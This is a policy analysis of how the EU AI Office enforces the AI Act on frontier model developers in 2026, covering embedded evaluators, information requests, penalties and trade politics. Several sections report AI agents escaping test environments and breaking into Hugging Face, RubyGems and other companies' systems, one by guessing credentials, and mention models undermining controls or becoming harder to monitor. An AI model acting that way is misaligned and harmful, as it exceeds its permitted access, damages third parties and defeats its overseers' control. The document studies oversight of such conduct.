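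Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face hack to argue for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside evaluators have usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the hack arose much earlier in development, so a test at that stage couldn't have caught it. Testing the final model also reveals little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

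In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies endorsed the idea of embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets out what would make this credible. The signatories want evaluators to be financially independent of the company, to control what they publish, and to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to be protected against retaliation for unflattering findings and to make their disagreements public, and they want several evaluator organisations in each company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

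OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allows Apollo to explain the agreed limits on its access in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

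For the AI Office, the main weakness is that these evaluators work under agreements with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum wants them to have unfiltered communication with company boards and "other privileged oversight bodies", which could include the Office but don't have to. An evaluator who finds a serious breach might therefore tell the board but not the Office, and publish a redacted report months later. Officials could still use that report to work out which documents to demand. The most useful reports would follow the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

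The Office has begun to take an interest in embedded evaluation. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on the subject, planned for January 2027. The topics include what evaluators should be able to see, how long a provider may delay publication, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. The stated aim is to gather opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". That wording could matter later, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models by methods that reflect the state of the art. If embedded evaluation becomes the accepted standard, a developer that refuses it will find it harder to defend its testing.

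Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Public officials could report straight to the Office, and the developer couldn't choose them or threaten to end their contract. But nothing in the Act's rules on models lets the Commission station staff in a company, so the plan would need the developers' consent or a new law. A team of six at each of 11 leading developers would also take 66 people, more than the whole AI safety unit. Hungary may favour a wider agreement, since its minister Zoltán Tanács called in December for an international accord on developing AI safely (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

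### Making safety decisions comparable

Martino Lena thinks access alone won't be enough, because developers also decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. In a technical report, these judgements can look like method. The proposed remedy is a public list, owned by the Office, of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make such a choice. The list wouldn't tell providers what to decide, but each provider would state what it decided at each point and why.

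With such a list, the Office could quickly see that one company counts refusals as successes and another as failures, and ask the second to explain. The list would also turn vague assurances into specific statements, which are easier to disprove, but it wouldn't show whether a company had answered truthfully.

### Reports from employees and customers

An employee can give the Office knowledge from inside the company, which is otherwise the hardest kind for it to get. The European Commission promises to keep reports made through its whistleblower tool confidential. Downstream companies can also complain, but they rarely have inside knowledge.

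A good tip can save the Office months of work. If a Larkfield engineer tells it that 300 accounts had access to the weights on a certain date, officials can ask for that day's access list. They don't need to understand the whole security system first, and Larkfield can't answer with only a general description of its policies.

The whistleblower tool depends on people being willing to use it. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but most of the relevant engineers work in the United States or China, where EU law gives them little practical protection against dismissal. In a small team, an employer might also guess who reported a particular fact. The Office can't rely on tips for enforcement, but it should be ready to act on them quickly.

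### Whether penalties for misleading answers are enough

One reply to these difficulties is that the Office doesn't need to check everything. Companies have good reason to tell the truth, because one that gives the Office false information risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A lie in a formal answer would also involve lawyers, managers and engineers, any of whom might later reveal it.

This depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose Larkfield expects a fine of €100 million if it admits that its security is poor. If it lies and the Commission finds out, it pays that €100 million plus another €100 million for the lie. A company that cares only about money will lie unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the penalty for the lie is €300 million instead, a chance above 25% is enough to keep it honest. Heavier penalties therefore reduce the checking the Office has to do, but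 they have no effect if the company believes that nobody can check.

In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information when it bought WhatsApp. Facebook had said in 2014 that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The Commission returned to the question after WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The fine came nearly three years after Facebook's statement, and it followed an announcement that exposed the problem. A developer that neglects its safety tests has no reason to make a similar announcement.

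The threat works best for plain facts, such as how many people have access to the weights. It does little to prevent a poor test that the company describes accurately. Larkfield could ask its model 20 easy questions about viruses and report the results truthfully. A company might even prefer not to test its model thoroughly, since it can't conceal problems it hasn't found.

The fine may not cover a misleading model report, so the Office could follow up each report with a short request under Article 91, since the fine does cover misleading answers to those requests. It would ask the company to confirm the most important facts: which version it tested, how many attempts it made, how it scored refusals and which results it left out.

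## The first enforcement actions, August to December 2026

The July hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have shaped much of what the AI Office has done with its new powers. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not fined any company.

### The July incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were behind the attack. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

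MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a corporate blog. Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. One told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo. But the officials gave no dates, so the companies may have informed the Commission only an hour before publishing.

The timing matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure has little to lose by reporting. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé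 un incident de sécurité*.

### Letters to more than 30 companies

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other accounts give later dates, probably because the news took time to spread. A spokesman confirmed the requests two days after the Office sent them, and the Commission made a further statement on 1 September. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

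The requests had two strands. The broader one, on copyright and training-data summaries, went to more than 30 companies. The narrower one, on safety and security, went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital lists what the Commission wanted to know from them:

- how they protect their models and hardware, including against theft by other AI systems
- what access they give external evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
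- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen added on 9 October, at a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents, that the security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), which was the obvious thing to ask after July.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the rules on models do not allow this. A provider that ignored its letter could still argue that the title led it to believe a reply was optional.

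The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Some developers received no security questions because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This spares cooperative companies some paperwork, but a misleading answer in an informal meeting probably can't lead to a fine. The Office may therefore be least able to punish misleading answers from the companies it talks to most.

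The Commission has not published any replies to the August letters or said how many companies answered on time. This confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents other developers from learning which answers the Office finds acceptable.

### Missing training summaries

Copyright enforcement has had less attention than the hacking cases, but it may lead to a sanction more easily. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission sought more transparency from providers that had not published a summary of their training data. If most of the 30 or so recipients had not published one, many companies had still not met one of the Act's simplest requirements a year after it began to apply.

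Some providers may have a valid reason for not yet complying, because models released before the August 2025 cut-off have extra time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models qualify and to document their reasoning.

To prove a breach, the Office only has to establish when the company placed the model on the EU market and check the company's website. The legal questions that complicate the hacking cases don't arise. If a company with a new model still hadn't published a summary by mid-2027, and the Commission had only written to it, that would be stronger evidence of weakness than the lack of a fine against OpenAI. In September, Risto Uuk called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act.

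### The incident that OpenAI did not report

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software written in Ruby. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

The connection with OpenAI became public only in September, when independent security researchers published their findings. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the attempts to exploit the flaw.

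A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported another case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

OpenAI may be legally right. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A few days without new registrations at a software registry don't obviously qualify. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that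 future incidents may not be.

The RubyGems incident is a worse sign for the Office than the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI reported the hack, which the victim had already made public, but it didn't report the RubyGems incident, which outsiders linked to the company four months later. If developers report only what is about to become public anyway, the Office will learn little from their reports that it couldn't read in the press.

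### From voluntary documents to formal questions

After July, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a 14 October Euronews article that Constantin summarises. Euronews described the Commission as investigating both companies.

This is the best evidence so far for the Commission's claim that it starts with dialogue and will use its formal powers if dialogue fails. The officials had said in July that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". They then decided that the informal answers weren't good enough and followed up formally with two American companies that had signed the Code and were cooperating. This was only one step up, but the Office probably wouldn't have taken it if it had resolved to avoid all confrontation.

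In November, Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg dates the requests about the breaches to October, so Henning may have been describing a second round of requests or giving the first public account of the same letters.

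On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both companies have therefore replied, but there is no public information on whether they answered fully.

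Other developers have had similar incidents. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. Borak also mentions an incident at Meta. The reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. That could reflect how serious the incidents were, or how many cases a unit of about 40 people can handle.

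### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

A case over the July incidents would have to get past Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". Both companies were running tests when their models escaped.

On the narrow reading, the Office's powers don't cover unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. A model that no customer can use isn't yet a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports this reading, since it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But Gori sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing.

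The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the company retires the model. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate a model before they first place it on the market, which would be an odd requirement if the duties began only on the day of release.

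Defenders of the narrow reading reply that a company releasing a model must be able to show that it tested the model beforehand, just as a carmaker must have crash-tested a car before selling it. It doesn't follow that the regulator can punish the carmaker for an accident with a prototype. "Development" in Article 55 could refer to risks that arise in development and remain at release, such as a hidden flaw from poisoned training data. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

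The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A model that is attacking a real company has left the laboratory, but OpenAI didn't intend its agents to hack Hugging Face, so the exception fits an accidental escape badly.

How early the Office can supervise a model depends on which of these readings applies. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, trains a model far more capable than anything it sells and keeps it in-house for a year. During a test, the model breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon. On the narrow reading, the Office couldn't demand an incident report or fine Larkfield for a poor risk assessment of that model, although the hospital could sue and French prosecutors could investigate under other laws. On the broad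 reading, the Office could have asked about Larkfield's precautions as soon as the main training run began.

Even then, the Office couldn't use its strongest sanction, because it can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market. It would have to rely on fines and mitigation measures. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these measures could include restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. Pandit also pointed out that a provider can get around market restrictions by saying it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one.

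Internal use is a separate problem from testing. A developer may use an unreleased model for months, for example to write the company's own software. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product to others and that don't affect people's rights. The Office could use the first condition to argue that the duties do apply if the model writes much of the code for the chatbot that the company sells. This argument would probably cover much of frontier developers' internal use, but no court has ruled on it.

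The Commission may not need to win the whole dispute. One of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, a test of that model did not come "prior to" its release, and the exclusion doesn't cover it. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did the damage, and the Office would need the company's logs to check. Bloomberg's sources describe a bolder theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would be wise to argue the narrower point first and use the bolder theory only if necessary, because losing in court on that theory would show every developer that its unreleased models are out of reach.

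### Breaches before August 2026

The incidents at RubyGems and Hugging Face also happened during the year when providers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that a company can't be liable for a fine that the law did not yet provide for. The Commission could answer that the penalties had been public since 2024, but this answer is weak because their start date had been public too.

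The problem is smaller for failures that continued after 2 August. OpenAI had still not formally reported RubyGems by mid-September, six weeks into the enforcement period. If RubyGems was a serious incident, that failure continued after the deadline. If the company's test environment was as insecure in August as in July, the Commission could also use the July hack as evidence of a later breach. This may be why the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their practices. A company that fixed everything by 1 August would be hard to fine, but one that changed little would have to explain why it hadn't done more after two public failures.

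### Powers not yet used

As of 6 December, requests for information were the only formal power over model providers that the Commission was known to have used. It had not announced that it had:

- demanded access to a model for an evaluation
- requested corrective or mitigation measures
- ordered interim measures
- restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model
- made a company's commitments binding
- opened proceedings that could lead to a fine

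The spokesperson's statement settles the point for OpenAI and Anthropic. For other companies, the main evidence is the Commission's silence, which is weaker evidence because the Commission also did not disclose the names of the August recipients.

If the replies are insufficient, the Office's next step could be an evaluation, but it would reveal less than usual in these two cases. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol now could show how good the model is at breaking out of a test environment, but not how well OpenAI had secured its test environment in July. The Office needs the company's records from the time to judge that. It can also compare OpenAI's account with an investigation of the hack published in August by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

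### The pace compared with the DSA

The DSA's duties for the first group of large platforms began on 25 August 2023. The table shows the number of days from that date and from 2 August 2026.

| Step | DSA | AI Act, model providers |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request for information | Day 48 (X) | Day 22 (more than 30 companies) |
| First formal proceedings | Day 115 (X) | None by day 126 |

The AI Office was quicker than the DSA team to request information, and it asked far more companies at once. The DSA team sent its first requests to one or two companies at a time. It didn't write to a large group until January 2024, when it sent requests to 17 platforms and search engines, as Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reported. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, the AI Office will be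 a few weeks to about two months behind the DSA team's pace.

After its first DSA case, the Commission questioned eight services about the risks of generative AI in March 2024 and opened a formal inquiry into AliExpress, according to IAPP's *European Commission requests information from multiple VLOPs, VLOSEs under DSA* (2024). One of the eight was Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Microsoft didn't answer. On 17 May the Commission demanded the information by 27 May and warned of possible sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*. That warning came two months after the first questions. The AI Office took a similar time, at most two and a half months, to move from its talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in late July to formal requests.

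A slower start under the AI Act would be understandable. In the case against X, the Commission could see some of the evidence on the website, such as the blue check marks that anyone could buy, while evidence about a developer's testing is inside the company. The Commission also has stronger tools under the DSA, which lets it conduct interviews and inspections, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted. But the AI Office had already spent a year talking to developers when its powers began, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted the basic facts, so the Office didn't have to discover that something had gone wrong.

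The absence of a fine is still almost no evidence that the AI Office is unwilling to impose one. The Commission opened its case against X within four months but took almost two more years to fine the company. Even a determined AI Office would need time to read the replies, establish what happened, and give the companies a chance to defend themselves.

Whether the Commission opens proceedings is more informative. Suppose that in August a developer thought the Office was equally likely to be serious or timid, and that a serious Office would have a 60% chance of opening a case by the end of January and a timid one a 20% chance. The developer should raise its estimate that the Office is serious from 50% to 75% if the Commission opens a case by then, and lower it to 33% if it doesn't.

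## Political willingness to sanction American companies

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the Commission has fined Apple, Meta, X and Google, and the US government has objected every time. The Commission has not yet had to decide whether to fine an AI developer despite such objections, so these fines are the best evidence of what it would do. They suggest that it would fine OpenAI or Anthropic if the case were solid, but later than it could and for much less than the maximum.

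### How the Commission decides on a fine

Suppose the AI Office concludes that Larkfield, the fictional American developer, should pay a €200 million fine for leaving its weights poorly protected. The Office's staff draft a decision, which their superiors in DG CONNECT and then Virkkunen have to approve. The draft also goes to the Commission's Legal Service and other departments with an interest in the case, which for an American company would probably include the department that negotiates trade. The commissioners' personal advisers try to settle any disagreements before the draft reaches the College, which is the 27 commissioners acting together.

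The College can adopt the fine at its weekly meeting or by written procedure, in which the text circulates and passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Any commissioner can stop a written procedure by asking for a discussion. Fourteen votes could adopt the fine, but the commissioners rarely vote, and von der Leyen controls the agenda. A commissioner who worries about tariffs may therefore be able to delay the fine by asking for more time, without having to win an argument about Larkfield's security.

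Lesser steps need approval from fewer people. In competition cases, the College usually lets the responsible commissioner open proceedings alone, and it could do the same for AI.

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but commissioners can still consider the effect of a fine on exports. Trade has no place in the legal reasoning for a fine, but the Commission has wide discretion over which cases to pursue and when, and some discretion over the amount. Political influence would therefore usually show up as a delay, a smaller fine or a settlement, each of which can also have an innocent explanation. Documents rarely show which explanation is right. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that Virkkunen signed the 153-page decision of July 2026 on Google Search, but she signed for the whole Commission, so her signature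 doesn't show whether any commissioner was reluctant.

An independent agency would have no trade deal to protect, but independence alone would not make it willing to sanction American companies. Ireland's independent data protection authority, which supervises many American companies under the GDPR, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority had not wanted to impose a fine, but its counterparts in other countries overruled it.

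### The fines of 2025 and 2026

The table shows the main decisions under antitrust law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the DSA. Antitrust law and the DMA normally allow fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the DSA allows up to 6%. The shares of the maximum are rough and assume that the whole corporate group's turnover counts. The DSA dates come from the European Commission's log of its cases, which runs to 24 July 2026.

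| Company and law | Opened | Decided | Months | Fine | Share of maximum | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €500 million | 1.4% | Yes |
| Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €200 million | 1.3% | Yes |
| Google, antitrust | June 2021 | September 2025 | 50 | €2.95 billion | 9% | Announced |
| X, DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 | €120 million | Revenue not public | Yes |
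| Temu, DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million | About 6% | Not known |
| AliExpress, DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million | About 7% | Not known |
| Google, DMA (two decisions) | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €890 million | 2.5% together | Not known |

The fines on the American companies total €4.66 billion. But a list of fines leaves out the cases the Commission dropped, so it can overstate how tough an enforcer is.

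The DMA cases are a fairer test. On 25 March 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the Commission opened its first five cases for breaches of the DMA, all against Apple, Google or Meta. Four ended in fines after Trump had taken office. The Commission closed the fifth when Apple changed how iPhone users choose a browser. So in this group, the Commission fined every company that didn't fix the problem in time. In the first section's example, the Commission had a 50% chance of acting on a proven breach. A developer should probably assume a higher chance once the Commission has opened a case. The five cases don't show how often the Commission was too cautious to open an investigation.

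The fines have been far below the legal maximum. The July fines on Google were the largest total for any one company under the DMA, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026). But McNeil's *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2025 revenue at $403 billion, so the Commission could have imposed around 40 times as much. If Larkfield paid the same share of its maximum as Apple did, its fine would be about €8 million.

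Factors other than politics could also explain why Apple and Meta were fined less than Google. Google's antitrust fine covered conduct going back to 2014, whereas the DMA's duties had applied to Apple and Meta for only about a year. In antitrust cases, the Commission also has guidelines that tie the fine to the company's sales in the affected market. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no comparable formula, so the commissioners would have more room to choose a low figure, for political or other reasons.

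How close the Commission's fine on X came to the legal maximum depends on which companies' turnover is counted. Outside estimates put X's own revenue at around €2.5 billion a year, which would make the maximum €150 million and the fine 80% of it. If the turnover of Elon Musk's other companies also counted, the fine would be a tiny share of the maximum.

Large fines can take many years to become final. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion from a 2018 Commission decision, made during Trump's first term. A company that waits for a friendlier commissioner may still face the fine after several commissioners have held the post.

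### Where the Commission hesitated

The best-documented case of hesitation came in September 2025. The Commission had planned to announce Google's antitrust fine on a Monday, but Reuters reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected because Washington had not yet lowered its tariffs on European cars as agreed. The Commission announced the fine that Friday. This is good evidence that trade concerns can delay a case at the last moment, but the delay lasted four days and the fine was still nearly €3 billion.

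The Commission's treatment of X is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that officials were delaying the decision until the trade talks with Washington became clearer. The two sides reached a deal later that month, but the Commission didn't fine X until December. That decision covered only part of the investigation, so the €120 million fine isn't necessarily a retreat from the more than $1 billion that earlier press reports had mentioned as possible. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive among the breaches. The Commission left the more serious questions, about illegal content and disinformation, for later.

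Before the Commission fined Apple and Meta, Reuters reported that the Commission was aiming for modest fines. Reuters's sources gave three reasons: the breaches had been short, the Commission cared more about compliance than punishment, and it wanted to avoid provoking Trump. There is no way to tell how much each reason counted.

The DMA fine on Google allows a rough estimate of the delay. The headline of Tageblatt's *EU trotzt Trump und verhängt Millionen-Strafe gegen Google* (2026) says the fine came after long hesitation. Google received the Commission's preliminary findings in March 2025 and the fine 16 months later. For Apple and Meta, the same stage took about ten months. If politics explains the whole difference, it delayed the fine by about six months. It probably explains less, because Google was negotiating over changes to its services during that time. The European Commission's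 *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also praises Google for "substantial progress towards compliance".

There is decent evidence that American pressure delays decisions and weaker evidence that it reduces fines, but there is no known case since 2025 in which it cancelled one. A few months' delay matters more for AI than for search engines, because by the time the Commission fined a developer for a poorly tested model, the company might have released two better ones.

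### American threats and their results

The US government has answered each fine with a threat or with something stronger.

| Decision | American response |
|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, April 2025 | The White House called the fines economic extortion. |
| Google (antitrust), September 2025 | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation. |
| X, December 2025 | The US Trade Representative threatened European service companies. The State Department banned five Europeans from entering the country. |
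| Google (DMA), July 2026 | Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. |

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. In September 2025 Trump called the EU's fine on Google discriminatory and said he was prepared to use this power, according to JURIST's *EU fines Google $3.46B for antitrust violations* (2025). He had evidently not used it against the EU's digital laws by the following July, when 25 American lawmakers were still asking him to, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) and Corlin and Ruffino's *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (2026).

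The Commission fined Google two days after Stanciuc's article appeared. The timing suggests that the Commission does not always put trade first, because it had good reasons to wait. Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The two sides had also begun to discuss the DMA, which Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in April was happening "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). Greer responded to the fine that a real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*).

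Trump announced the investigation the next day and promised to start it immediately. Three days later it was still not on the Trade Representative's official list, according to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026). A new investigation would take months. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that Trump could instead revive an old investigation into European digital taxes, and that he has carried out some past tariff threats and retreated from others.

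On 25 November the Commission told Washington to keep to the 15% limit on tariffs agreed in 2025, and rejected American complaints about industrial overproduction in Europe, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026). There is no public sign that the Google fine has led to a tariff, but a link would be hard to establish because Washington can always give another reason. On the day of the fine, the White House announced new tariffs on the EU and other trading partners over alleged forced labour. The Commission chose not to retaliate because those tariffs stayed within the 15% limit.

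That limit is worth far more to the EU than any fine. The EU exports more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a tariff increase of one percentage point would cost exporters and their American customers about €5 billion a year. The Google fine was €890 million. If the commissioners had compared only these sums, a small chance of higher tariffs would have deterred them. They fined Google anyway, presumably because they think that giving in would invite more threats and that a law applied only to companies without powerful political backing would soon lose its authority.

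Washington has also threatened particular companies and people. After the EU fined X, the US Trade Representative named European companies with free access to the American market, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI, and said American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. If the EU sanctioned OpenAI, Washington could therefore retaliate against Mistral, the EU's only well-known frontier developer.

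A week later, in late December 2025, the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four people who work for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. An official who signs a decision against an American company may now fear being personally barred from the United States. But on 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a new investigation into X and its AI chatbot, Grok. By 24 July, the Commission had logged no preliminary findings in that case.

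### Does the record apply to AI developers?

The commissioners who would decide on an AI fine also approved the fines on Google, and Virkkunen is responsible for all three laws. When the Commission announced the July fines, she promised it would "not hesitate" to use its tools. But an AI case would differ in ways that could make the Commission more cautious.

A case under Article 55 would look more like the Commission's cases against Temu and AliExpress than its case against X, which it fined for things that outsiders could largely see for themselves. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that the Temu decision relied heavily on a poor risk assessment from 2024, and Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* describes AliExpress's breach as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks. Temu and AliExpress are both Chinese, and as of 24 July 2026 the Commission had not fined any American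 company for a bad risk assessment under the DSA.

On 10 July 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Meta in breach of EU law*, so the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The case may be hard to defend in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that its legal basis is contestable and that the announcement is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. An AI developer could still learn more from the outcome than from the Google fines, because it would show whether the Commission is prepared to tell a large American company that its risk assessment was inadequate.

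AI enforcement also has fewer natural supporters than DMA enforcement. European hotels, shops and app developers stand to gain when Google has to treat them better, and they complain loudly when a case stalls. Google's President of Global Affairs, Kent Walker, blamed the DMA fine on "a small group of self-serving complainants". If the Commission postponed a decision on Larkfield's security, the complaints would come from safety organisations and a few MEPs. The companies that use Larkfield's model would mostly want it to stay on sale.

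American resistance could also start well before a fine. Greer called two other DMA measures, concerning Android and Google Search, "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft". Larkfield's lobbyists could make the same accusation about a demand for access to its weights, and the accusation would sound more plausible. The AI Office may therefore need political support even to evaluate an American model.

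On the other hand, the usual American accusation of protectionism is a poor fit for AI safety. EU Law Analysis (2026) rejects that accusation against the DSA, noting that nearly half of the companies under the Commission's direct supervision are not American. A case about models that broke into other companies' computers would be even harder to present as a scheme to help European business. The Hugging Face hack also alarmed politicians in Washington. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to throttle or shut them down, according to The Next Web. Some members of Congress would find it awkward to attack the EU for asking OpenAI about the same hack.

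### Dependence on American models and cloud services

The EU depends on American companies for cloud computing as well as AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70% of the European cloud market, and McNeil reports that the EU now regards its reliance on these companies as a serious weakness. Mistral's models are still behind the best American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who follows the AI Act, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

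The US government's June export order on Mythos 5 showed that it can cut off foreign users, although the order was unrelated to European fines. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US government imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. European officials may worry about losing access to American services even if they think it unlikely, because hospitals and ministries couldn't replace their cloud services in a week.

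This dependence makes the Commission much less willing to impose some sanctions than others. Larkfield's customers wouldn't notice a fine of €50 million, but if the Commission ordered the model off the market, thousands of them would complain to the commissioners the same day. So a developer can reasonably expect a fine but doubt that the Commission would withdraw a widely used model except in an emergency.

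Companies can also exploit this dependence without help from Washington. Apple has held back iPhone features in the EU and blamed the DMA. An AI developer could release its next model in Europe three months late and let its customers complain to the Commission. But rivals would take some of those customers, and the tactic works only if the developer's model is clearly better than theirs.

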